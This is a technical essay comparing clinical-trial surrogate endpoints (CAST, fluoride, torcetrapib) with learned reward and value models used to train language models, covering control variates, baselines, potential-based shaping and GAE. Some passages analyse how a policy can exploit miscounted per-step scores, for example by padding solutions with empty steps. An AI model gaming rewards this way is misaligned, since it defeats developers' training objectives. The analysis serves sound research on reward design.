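Surrogates help only through patients whose outcomes are missing. The patients with both measurements show how S relates to T, and this relation helps to fill in the missing outcomes. If a share q of outcomes is available at random, and there are no background variables, the reduction in variance within each arm is proportional to

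(1 − q)/q × Var(E[T | S])

The multiplier (1 − q)/q is 9 when one outcome in ten is observed, 1 when half are, and 0 when all are. The bound for complete data does not involve S, so surrogates add nothing once every outcome is observed.

This seems to conflict with another result from Athey and colleagues, that assuming surrogacy reduces the variance even when every outcome is available. At Riverside, with six quarters of surrogates, the assumption would cut the standard error to a third. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the results differ because the gain comes from assuming surrogacy, and observing the surrogate is not enough. If investigators know that a treatment affects T only through S, any difference in T between treated and untreated patients with the same S must be chance, so they can discard it. Without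 that knowledge, the difference might be part of the treatment's effect, so they have to keep it along with its noise.

The assumption can therefore bring a smaller gain when the surrogate is more predictive, because there is less chance variation to discard. The result also contradicts the 2020 preprint that derived the four bounds, which remarks that assuming surrogacy brings no further gain even when surrogacy holds.

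Liu and colleagues compared the two uses of a surrogate in a trial with 2,139 HIV patients. The outcome was a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after 96 weeks. This count was missing for 37% of patients. The surrogate was the count after 20 weeks, which was available for everyone.

| Use of the 20-week count | Estimated effect (cells per mm³) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 9.6 |
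| Auxiliary measurement | 62.1 | 9.2 |
| Surrogate, assuming surrogacy | 31.5 | 3.9 |

Using the early count as an auxiliary measurement improved precision slightly and left the estimate almost unchanged. Treating it as a surrogate for the week-96 count cut the standard error by more than half but also halved the estimate. Surrogacy requires treated and untreated patients with the same early count and background to have the same average count at week 96, but the treated patients had about 37 more cells. Liu and colleagues' bias formula, which uses this kind of leftover effect, predicted an error of −31.2 cells, close to the actual gap of −30.6 between the two estimates.

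They also propose a method that averages the two estimates, with a weight that depends on how far apart they are and how noisy each is. In this trial, it gave the surrogacy estimate a weight of only 8%. The combined estimate, 59.6, avoided most of the bias, but its confidence interval was slightly wider than the auxiliary estimate's.

### Complete and partial solutions

In training, the program that checks a complete solution returns the same verdict every time it checks the same text, unless the tests are random or sometimes time out. If S in the law of total variance is the whole text of the solution, then Var(T | S) is 0 and the prediction E[T | S] equals T, so an outcome reward model has no chance variation to remove.

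The reward model's scores may still vary less than the verdicts. If it gives 0.6 to every solution in a large group of similar ones, and 60% of them pass, its scores don't distinguish the solutions that pass from those that fail. The policy needs to learn that difference.

Suppose a policy gets stuck and picks one of ten plausible answers, which turns out to be right. Once the policy has written down that answer, the solution passes with certainty, because the luck was only in choosing it. Just before the guess, the chance of passing was about 10%, so a prediction made at that point could contain less noise than the final result.

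A value model predicts the chance that a partial solution will succeed. The same partial solution can pass or fail depending on how the policy happens to continue it. Developers can also estimate the chance of success by sampling several continuations and averaging their results, which gives an estimate that is right in expectation but noisy. Using the value model's prediction instead avoids the sampling noise, but the prediction may be wrong.

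Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3. One rollout then has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the mean of n independent rollouts has variance 0.21/n. This is also its mean squared error, because the mean is unbiased. A fixed prediction has a squared error equal to the square of its distance from 0.3, so it does better only if that distance is less than √(0.21/n):

| Rollouts | Variance of their mean | Error below which a prediction does better | Predictions that do better |
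|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0 to 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
| 64 | 0.0033 | 0.06 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

A model can easily be more accurate than a single rollout. Even one that always predicts 0 is more accurate here, but it cannot distinguish a promising start from a hopeless one. For training, the differences between predictions matter more than their average accuracy.

Predictions also compare less favourably with observed outcomes when their errors are systematic. Sampling noise in different rollouts averages out over a training run, but an error that all predictions share does not. With one rollout from each of 1,000 partial solutions that all have a 0.3 chance of success, the standard error of the average outcome is about 0.014. A value model that overestimates every chance by 0.05 would be more accurate than a single rollout on each partial solution, but its average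 would still be off by 0.05.

Developers can also combine the two estimates. If the prediction is off by 0.1 and there are eight rollouts, the best weighted average puts 72% of the weight on the prediction. Its mean squared error is 0.007, compared with 0.010 for the prediction alone and 0.026 for the rollouts alone. With 64 rollouts, the best weight on the prediction falls to 25%. But choosing the weight requires knowing how wrong the prediction is, which is also the difficulty with Liu and colleagues' method. The same trade-off arises whenever developers assign credit to individual steps.

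### Correcting an average with predictions

There is a way to use a prediction without trusting it. Suppose developers want to know a policy's pass rate and have checked a random sample of its rollouts. They also have a prediction M for each rollout, and they know the average prediction over all rollouts, μ. If the average prediction in the sample is higher than μ, the sample probably contains too many easy cases, and its pass rate is probably too high. They can correct for this:

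corrected pass rate = mean of T − c × (mean of M − μ)

M is called a control variate. The sample mean of M equals μ on average, so the correction averages zero for any fixed c, however bad the predictions are. The variance is lowest when c = Cov(T, M) / Var(M), which multiplies it by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between T and M.

In practice μ is usually unknown, but predictions are often cheap, so developers can estimate μ from cases whose outcomes they have not checked. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Chen notes, it is closely related to an estimator that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. With n labelled cases and N separate unlabelled ones, the estimate is

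mean of T (labelled) + λ × [mean of M (unlabelled) − mean of M (labelled)]

Its variance is

[Var(T) − 2λ Cov(T, M) + λ² Var(M) (1 + n/N)] / n

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = Cov(T, M) / Var(M) × N/(n + N), and the variance becomes

Var(T)/n × [1 − r²N/(n + N)]

With r = 0.8, n = 100 and N = 900, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.424. The 100 labelled cases then give as much precision as about 236 would without predictions. The factor depends on how many outcomes are missing as well as on the quality of the predictions:

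| Labelled cases out of 1,000 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.424 | 0.188 |
| 500 | 0.875 | 0.680 | 0.549 |
| 900 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.910 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, even excellent predictions add nothing because every outcome is available, which agrees with the efficiency bounds. A model that overestimates every case by 0.2 does not change any row, since the error appears in both averages of M and cancels. If the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, the best λ is 0 and the estimate is the ordinary mean.

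The method requires that the labelled cases be a random sample and that the model not be trained on the cases used for the correction, which splitting the data can ensure. Chen found that the method failed when the earliest participants supplied all the labels and the treatment effect changed over time. It also became unreliable when successes were rare. In a sample of 30,000 users, few of whom bought anything, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time.

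In reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes, checking usually takes so little time and compute that developers have no reason to leave a rollout unlabelled. This is the main obstacle to using the method, which makes more sense when checking takes most of the time or compute, for example if a test suite runs for hours.

### Why a wrong baseline is safe and a wrong reward is not

One kind of control variate is useful even when every rollout has been checked. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy writes output y for problem x, and let R(y) be the checked reward. The gradient of the expected reward is

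E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make y more likely. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward changes this expectation by

E[b(x) ∇log π(y | x)] = b(x) Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b(x) Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

The second equality holds because π∇log π equals ∇π. The probabilities of all possible outputs always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero. The proof requires only that the baseline not depend on the output the policy sampled, so b(x) does not have to be accurate. When the gradient concerns a single token, the baseline may depend on all the text before that token, so a value model can serve as the baseline.

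The baseline's contribution has a known average of zero, so estimating that average requires no unlabelled cases. This is consistent with the efficiency bounds because a baseline depends only on what came before the sampled text. It is more like a patient's background characteristics than a surrogate measured after treatment.

A policy with just two possible outputs shows the effect. Suppose it writes the right answer with probability 0.3, and its only parameter is the log-odds of doing so. Then ∇log π is 0.7 for the right answer and −0.3 for the wrong one. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected gradient is

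0.3 × (1 − b) × 0.7 + 0.7 × (0 − b) × (−0.3) = 0.21

for every value of b. The variance of a single-rollout estimate is 0.21 × (0.7 − b)². Without a baseline this is 0.103, and with the correct success rate of 0.3 as the baseline it falls to 0.034. An absurd baseline of 2 raises it to 0.355, which makes training slower but does not change what it aims at on average. (This is variance in the estimated gradient, where less is better; Razin and colleagues use "reward variance" for the spread of rewards among a policy's outputs, where more can help.)

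GRPO's group mean breaks the condition slightly, because it includes the reward of the rollout being judged. In a group of eight, this multiplies the expected gradient by 7/8 without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts relative to others.

If a learned score M(y) replaces the checked reward in the same example, the expected gradient becomes 0.21 × [M(right) − M(wrong)]. If the score is 0.1 too high for both answers, the error cancels, as it would for a baseline. But if M(right) is 0.4 and M(wrong) is 0.6, the expected gradient is −0.042, and training makes the right answer less likely. More rollouts would make the estimate of this gradient more precise without correcting its sign.

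Even a perfectly calibrated score can have this problem. Let P(s) be the share of rollouts with score s, and m(s) the share of those that pass. Splitting the pass rate by score, as in the argument for Prentice's conditions, gives its gradient two parts:

∇(pass rate) = Σ_s m(s) ∇P(s) + Σ_s P(s) ∇m(s)

Training on the calibrated score gives only the first sum. The second sum is zero if the score satisfies full capture, so using the score as the reward relies on the same assumption as the surrogate index. In the surrogate paradox example, a gradient based on the score alone would include the 12-point gain but not the 18-point loss.

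A baseline is safe because its errors don't affect the expected gradient, but for the same reason it can't rank failures on the hardest problems. When all eight rollouts fail, it gives them the same advantage, as do the invented rewards that He and colleagues add. Ranking them requires a score that depends on what each rollout contains, and errors in that score affect the expected gradient.

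## Assigning credit to the steps that led to an outcome

A failed solution may contain nine sound steps and one mistake, and a correct one may contain an unnecessary detour. The program returns only one pass-or-fail result for the whole solution, after the last step. Tracing a delayed reward back to the actions that led to it is difficult, and reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual remedy of estimating, before the reward arrives, how good an action was.

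### Value and advantage of a partial solution

Let s_t be the problem together with the first t steps of a solution. Its value, V(s_t), is the chance that the current policy will pass if it continues from that text. The advantage of step t is the change it makes to this chance:

A_t = V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

The general definition subtracts the value of a state from the expected reward after a particular action in that state. When the action is writing some text, the next state is just the longer text, so the two definitions agree.

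Take a correct solution with four steps:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing afterwards | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Advantage | – | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The advantages sum to 0.8, the final 1.0 minus the initial 0.2, because the intermediate values cancel. GRPO would instead give all four steps the same positive advantage, so it would reinforce step 2 as strongly as step 3.

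Over enough rollouts, the verdicts would correct this. The policy passes 40% of the time after step 2, compared with an average of 50% over all the ways it might continue from step 1. But a single pass-or-fail result after step 2 has a standard deviation of 0.49, nearly five times the 0.10 difference. Even if the 50% were known exactly, it would take about 96 continuations of the same text through step 2 for the difference to reach two standard errors, and a policy seldom writes the same long text twice.

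A value model avoids this problem by pooling verdicts from similar texts. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains such a model on final outcomes alone, then labels each step by the relative change in the model's score, using a threshold to locate the first error. In the example, step 2 lowers the score by 20%.

That drop need not mean that step 2 is wrong, because the step could be valid algebra that leads into a longer calculation. A false step that the policy usually corrects might barely lower the value. Value and advantage depend on what this policy is likely to do next, so they change as the policy improves.

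### Rewarding scores or rewarding changes

Suppose the policy adds an empty step after step 3, such as a sentence promising to proceed carefully. The chance of passing stays at 0.9. The added sentence earns 0 if training rewards changes in the score, but +0.9 if training sums the raw scores.

The original solution has a raw total of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.8. Ten empty steps would raise it to 11.8. A wrong solution that scores 0.5 on each of ten steps before failing would total 5.0, more than the original solution even if the checked reward adds a point to the original's total. The scores here are all accurate, and the problem comes entirely from how training adds them up.

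*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay their ending. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids the accumulation but can still change which attempts training prefers. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells an older case in which a program learning to steer a simulated bicycle rode in circles to collect an added reward. Because the step-score version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* sums normalised scores, only an extra step with an above-average score raises the total there. (The Clip and Delta corrections, which researchers have tried in language-model training, target the same kind of inflation.)

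### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that cannot cause this. Choose any function Φ of the partial solution, called a potential, and add to the reward of each step

F_t = γΦ(s_t) − Φ(s_{t−1})

where γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The theorem is that the same policies are optimal with and without this addition.

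The proof is short. Take γ = 1, which suits a task where only the final result counts, and add up the shaped rewards over N steps. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

Σ(r_t + F_t) = Σr_t + Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Φ(s_0) depends only on the problem, so the policy cannot affect it. If Φ(s_N) is 0 for every finished solution, shaping shifts all totals for that problem by the same constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With γ below 1, the final term becomes γ^N Φ(s_N) and the same argument holds.

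The requirement that finished solutions have a potential of 0 is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of 0 with γ = 1, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so training favors the ending with no reward. Setting both final potentials to 0 restores the correct order.

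Beyond that, Φ can be as wrong as you like. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not depend on the potential's accuracy and survives changes to the potential during training. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless one assumes more about the task. (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task.)

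With V as the potential, the shaping terms in the example are +0.3, −0.1, +0.5 and −0.9, the last because the finished solution has a potential of 0. Adding the checked reward of 1 to the final step gives +0.1, so the shaped rewards equal the four advantages. If the solution had failed, the last step would have received −0.9.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats this construction as an ideal for step credit and claims no guarantee from it, because the true V is unknown. This is more cautious than the theorem requires. A poor estimate of V makes the shaping less helpful but does not change the optimum, as long as training uses the estimate in exactly this form.

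Few uses of a learned score have this form. An outcome reward model mainly scores the finished solution, the only point where the potential has to be 0. If training keeps that score, the total becomes the checked reward plus Φ(s_N) minus a constant. The learned score is then an ordinary bonus, even if training spreads it across the steps as differences in Φ between them.

Sometimes developers want the bonus to change the objective. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces, all of which reached correct answers, so that it would learn to judge the quality of the reasoning rather than the correctness of the answer. A bonus from such a model is meant to reward some correct solutions more than others. That may be worth doing, but the shaping theorem doesn't show that it is.

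The theorem's protection also limits what shaping can do. If eight rollouts on a problem all fail, each has a shaped total of −Φ(s_0), whatever happened along the way. GRPO compares those totals, and because they are equal, it still learns nothing. Crediting each step with all the rewards from that step onward doesn't help much either. Step 2 would receive −0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is the checked result minus V(s_1). As Schulman and colleagues point out, shaping with full returns reduces to subtracting a baseline. To give step 2 its own −0.1, training has to ignore some of what came later and rely on the prediction instead.

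Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports a similar result for simple Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of action values. Under the usual rules for choosing actions, adding a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as using that potential as the table's starting values. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience gradually overrides.

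### A dial between results and predictions

Bootstrapping means using a later prediction in place of the eventual result. Let V̂ be the value model's estimate, with V̂ = 0 for a finished solution, and let r_t be the checked reward, which is 0 until the last step. The one-step estimate of an advantage is

δ_t = r_t + V̂(s_t) − V̂(s_{t−1})

Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, adds the later terms with shrinking weights:

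Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, each step's credit comes from the predictions just before and after it, and the check directly affects only the last step. At 1, the predictions in between cancel and leave the checked result minus V̂(s_{t−1}). With an accurate value model, the example solution gives:

| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
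| 0 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | +0.39 | +0.18 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| 1 | +0.80 | +0.50 | +0.60 | +0.10 |

These estimates come from one lucky rollout. Averaged over everything the policy might write after step 2, the estimate for that step is −0.1 at every setting of λ, so higher values only add noise.

Now suppose the value model is wrong about one text and gives 0.7 instead of 0.4 after step 2, perhaps because the step is confidently worded. The average credit for step 2 becomes −0.1 + 0.3(1 − λ):

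| λ | Average credit for step 2 | Weight of the checked result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 1 |

When λ is below 2/3, training reinforces a step that lowers the chance of passing. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias more harmful than noise because it can lead training to a poor policy no matter how much data is used. They also warn that a discount factor below 1 adds a separate bias, even when the value model is accurate.

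What counts as a step matters a great deal here. If every token is a step and λ is 0.95, the checked result has a weight of only 0.6% in the credit of a token 100 places before the end. A setting that looks close to 1 can leave most of a long solution dependent on the value model. (VinePPO avoids a learned value model by sampling continuations.)

### Whether training needs step labels

All of this would matter less if step labels contained information that outcomes lack, because developers would then have to get the labels somehow. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that outcomes are statistically nearly as good as step labels. They study a learner that has a fixed set of recorded attempts and receives either a reward for every step or only the total.

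Their method fits a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded totals, fills in the missing step rewards with it, and then runs any algorithm designed for step rewards. For n attempts of H steps each, the error in the estimated performance of a policy π is at most proportional to

H^{3/2} × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under π to how often it occurs in the recorded data.

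Surprisingly, C compares the probabilities of individual steps. A natural analysis would compare the probabilities of whole attempts, which can differ exponentially more. For example, suppose an attempt has 20 steps with two actions each, the actions in the data were chosen at random, and π always picks the first action. If the state is only the step number, each action π picks is twice as likely under π as in the data, so C = 2. The full sequence is 2^20 times as likely, or about a million.

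Errors in the fitted step rewards could go unnoticed if a reward that is too high at one step cancels one that is too low at another, leaving the total about right. The proof limits this by using the many routes into a state. What follows a state does not depend on how the attempt reached it, so if the errors before that state varied a lot from route to route, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the fit would be visibly poor.

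Such routes are rare in text, because when the state is everything written so far, there is only one way to reach it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level language models their coefficient essentially reduces to the one for whole sequences. In the 20-step example, C rises from 2 to about a million. Standard guarantees for learning from step rewards depend on the same coefficient, so neither step rewards nor outcome rewards gain an advantage, but the guarantees for both become weak.

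"Step reward" is also used in two senses. If only passing counts, the true step rewards in the four-step example are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which the verdict already provides. The labels that people pay for are judgements of whether a step is sound or promising, which are closer to V than to those rewards.

A second result from Jia and colleagues addresses that kind of label. They show that the advantage function of any reference policy μ can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best. For text this is the telescoping sum again, since the advantages under μ add up to the checked result minus μ's chance of passing at the start. (Process advantage verifiers reward steps on this principle.)

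Raw values under μ don't have this property. In the counterexample, the first step leads to state b or state c. The good action earns 1 from b and 2/3 from c, while the bad action earns 0 from b and 1/2 from c. The reference policy goes to b but takes the bad action in either state.

| Route | True reward | Sum of raw values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, then the good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
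| c, then the good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Training on the raw values picks the route through c and loses 1/3. Training on the advantages picks b, but only because it counts both steps. The first step alone still favors c (+1/2 against 0), because μ would miss the opportunity at b. Setting λ = 0 can therefore cause an error when the value model was fitted to an old policy. Refitting the model after the policy has learned the good action at b corrects the first step's credit.

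Using a network to predict the advantages directly brings back some risk, because its errors may not cancel between steps. The bound on the loss then grows with the number of steps, the square root of coverage and the network's root-mean-square error. It is safer to predict the value function V and take the differences between consecutive steps, provided that the verified outcome replaces the final prediction and training counts all the rewards that follow each step.

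Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the comparison to learners that gather their own data. Under a similar coverage condition, outcomes are again almost as good as step rewards. They also construct two-step problems with d-dimensional rewards where this condition doesn't hold. In these problems, a learner needs on the order of d² attempts with step feedback, but exponentially many with outcomes alone. They find that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail outright, because the policy may stay in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the model.

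### Information and a limited budget

Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between outcome and step supervision probably reflects weak algorithms rather than a lack of information. That may not reassure developers with a fixed budget, because the two are equivalent only up to powers of H, the number of steps. Holding the error bound steady as solutions lengthen requires n to grow as H³, so 20 steps require 8,000 times the n that one step does, although the bound may be loose. Chen and colleagues' general algorithm also requires solving an optimisation problem that they describe as computationally inefficient.

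Useful step labels can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a solution has ten steps with four options each, and only one combination passes. A random guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. If someone could say after each step whether it was right, the search would take at most four tries per step, or 40 in total.

Those labels could come from a person, or from a model that has learned from other problems which steps tend to work. Sampling continuations from each partial solution won't produce them, because nearly all the continuations fail too. The verdicts already contain information about which steps work for problems that the policy sometimes solves, and a value model extracts it faster. But when the policy never solves a problem, that information has to come from outside the problem's verdicts, and there are no passes to show whether the score is right.

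### How far a wrong score can move the optimum

Bahrpeyma sorts reward methods by whether they add to the task reward, replace it, redistribute it or leave it unchanged. With a learned score, it also helps to know how much of the pass rate could be lost if training optimised its signal perfectly. Let R be the checked reward and M a learned score between 0 and 1.

| Use of the score | Training signal | Possible loss in pass rate |
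|---|---|---|
| Baseline | R minus a prediction made beforehand | None |
| Shaping term | R plus changes in Φ, with Φ = 0 at the end | None |
| Bootstrapped return | A mixture of R and later predictions | None at λ = 1 or with accurate values; otherwise it depends on the errors |
| Added reward | R + wM | Up to w, or w times the number of steps if every step earns a score |
| Sole reward | M | All of it |

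When a score between 0 and 1 is added to the outcome reward with weight w, the policy that does best on the combined reward has a pass rate at most w below the best possible. Let p* be the best possible pass rate and m* the mean score of the policy that achieves it. If another policy, with pass rate p and mean score m, does best on the combined reward, then p + wm ≥ p* + wm*, so p* − p ≤ w(m − m*) ≤ w. With w = 0.1, a policy that passes 95% of the time with perfect scores gets 1.05, while one that always passes with scores of 0 gets 1.00. When every step earns a score, the policy can raise the limit by writing more steps.

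Bootstrapping carries intermediate risk only if developers keep refitting the value model to new verdicts. If the value model is frozen and λ = 0, bootstrapping is nearly as dangerous as using a learned model as the sole reward, because the check then directly affects only the final step.

The limit of w also applies only to the optimum and doesn't constrain individual updates. In a group where every rollout fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels w, so a bonus of 0.01 produces as large an update as if the learned score were the whole reward.

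## Clinical trials of drugs chosen by a surrogate

Doctors have prescribed several drugs to many thousands of patients because the drugs improved a surrogate, before anyone had measured their effects on survival or health. Later trials measured those effects, and they show whether a surrogate that had predicted outcomes well still did so once people chose treatments to improve it.

### How surrogates fail

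In 1996, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described the main ways a surrogate can fail. DeMets reprints their diagrams in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, and Fleming and Powers add newer cases in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (2012).

A surrogate may lie off the causal path from the disease to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if their count of CD4 immune cells is low. The amount of virus in the mother's blood influences both her CD4 count and the risk of infection, so a drug that raised CD4 counts late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the baby. A reward model would have the same fault if it favoured neat formatting because the better solutions in its training data happened to be neat. Training on its scores would make solutions neater but no more likely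 to be correct.

A disease can also act through several paths when the surrogate captures only one. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, the SmithKline Beecham vaccine did better on two leading antibody measures, but it prevented 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the Aventis Pasteur vaccine. Fleming and Powers think the most likely reason is that the Aventis Pasteur vaccine also triggered immune responses to other parts of the bacterium. A reward model that scored how a solution set up its equations, but not its arithmetic, could rank two policies wrongly in the same way.

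A surrogate can also miss a benefit. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, interferon-γ reduced recurrent serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well the patients' cells killed bacteria. The investigators had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the primary endpoint, to make the trial smaller and shorter. Similarly, a policy that learned a valid but unfamiliar method might pass the verifiable check more often without getting higher scores from the reward model.

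Finally, the treatment may have other effects that the surrogate does not measure. Epoetin raises haematocrit, the proportion of red cells in the blood. In a trial of 1,233 patients with kidney failure, those with a higher haematocrit died less often in both the standard-dose and high-dose groups. In a real case of the surrogate paradox, the high dose raised haematocrit yet increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly because it made blood clots more likely. In training, a reward for fuller explanations might make solutions so long that they hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and a score for explanation quality would not reflect this.

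Even when a drug affects the outcome mainly through the surrogate, investigators may not know how large the effect on the surrogate has to be or when to measure it. Reteplase and alteplase both dissolve clots in the arteries of the heart. In an early trial, 51% of patients on reteplase had normal blood flow an hour after treatment, compared with 37% on alteplase. But in a later trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day mortality was no lower on reteplase, at 7.43% compared with 7.22% on alteplase. Researchers then noticed that at 30 minutes in the early trial, more patients had normal blood flow on alteplase (39%) than on reteplase (27%).

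### Heart rhythm drugs in CAST

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. By the 1980s, many studies had shown that these patients were unusually likely to die suddenly from a disordered heart rhythm. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Michael Lauer recalls that some doctors wanted a placebo-controlled trial, but many others thought it would be unethical because the benefit seemed obvious. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs when the trial's results came out.

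The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first tested whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, and randomised only the patients in whom it did. Everyone who went on to receive encainide or flecainide in the main trial had therefore already shown the desired effect on the surrogate. The investigators stopped both drugs early, after an average of 10 months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
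|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so tracking these less serious events would not have revealed the added risk of death.

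The investigators could not establish why the drugs killed people. Maloney explains that such drugs can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make one more likely when the heart is short of blood. Counting extra beats would not detect either effect. Beta blockers, by contrast, improved survival after a heart attack in patients with these arrhythmias, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. Choosing drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats could therefore have ranked the lethal drugs above beta blockers.

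CAST enrolled people who had had a heart attack within the previous two years and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have since applied the trial's result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. Like evidence that a surrogate works, evidence that it fails is specific to the treatment and the patients.

### Fluoride and bone density

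People with low bone density have more fractures, and fluoride increases bone density. In a four-year trial, researchers randomly assigned 202 women with osteoporosis and previous vertebral fractures to 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. All the women received calcium.

Compared with placebo, fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. Yet the women taking fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

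The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the skeleton more fragile. A density scan measures a bone's mineral content, but bone that grew under fluoride may have been weaker for the same amount of mineral. Fluoride also reduced density by 4% in the shaft of a forearm bone, so the large gain in the spine was misleading about the skeleton as a whole.

Many of the women reduced their dose because of side effects, so a later analysis could compare different levels of exposure. In *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994) grouped the years of observation by spinal density. As average density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 g/cm², the rate of vertebral fractures fell to a low of 24 per 100 person-years, but at an average of 1.6 g/cm² it was 52. Higher density was associated with fewer fractures unless density had risen quickly or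 blood fluoride had risen a lot.

The women were not randomly assigned to density levels, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. But the pattern is consistent with a surrogate that predicts outcomes within its usual range and fails when a treatment pushes it far beyond that range. A reward model may similarly be accurate at the scores that the original policy's solutions receive, but not at the higher scores that training produces.

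Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* pooled 11 trials with 1,429 participants. After four years, fluoride had raised spinal density by 16.1%. The relative risk of a new vertebral fracture was 0.90 (95% interval 0.71 to 1.14), so a moderate benefit remained possible. The relative risk of other fractures was 1.85 (1.36 to 2.5), and the increase was clearest at high doses. Riggs and colleagues also thought that lower doses might moderately reduce vertebral fractures, so the dose may matter as much as the choice of surrogate.

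### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, even if they take statins. Trials of statins had shown that lowering LDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks and strokes. Torcetrapib raised HDL and lowered LDL by inhibiting CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles in the blood.

The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk, all of whom took the statin atorvastatin. Half also took torcetrapib. After a year, their HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% and their LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%. But their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than in the group taking only atorvastatin, and their death rate was 58% higher (95% interval 14% to 119%). The investigators planned an average follow-up of 4.5 years but stopped the trial after a median of 550 days, as NEJM Clinician reports.

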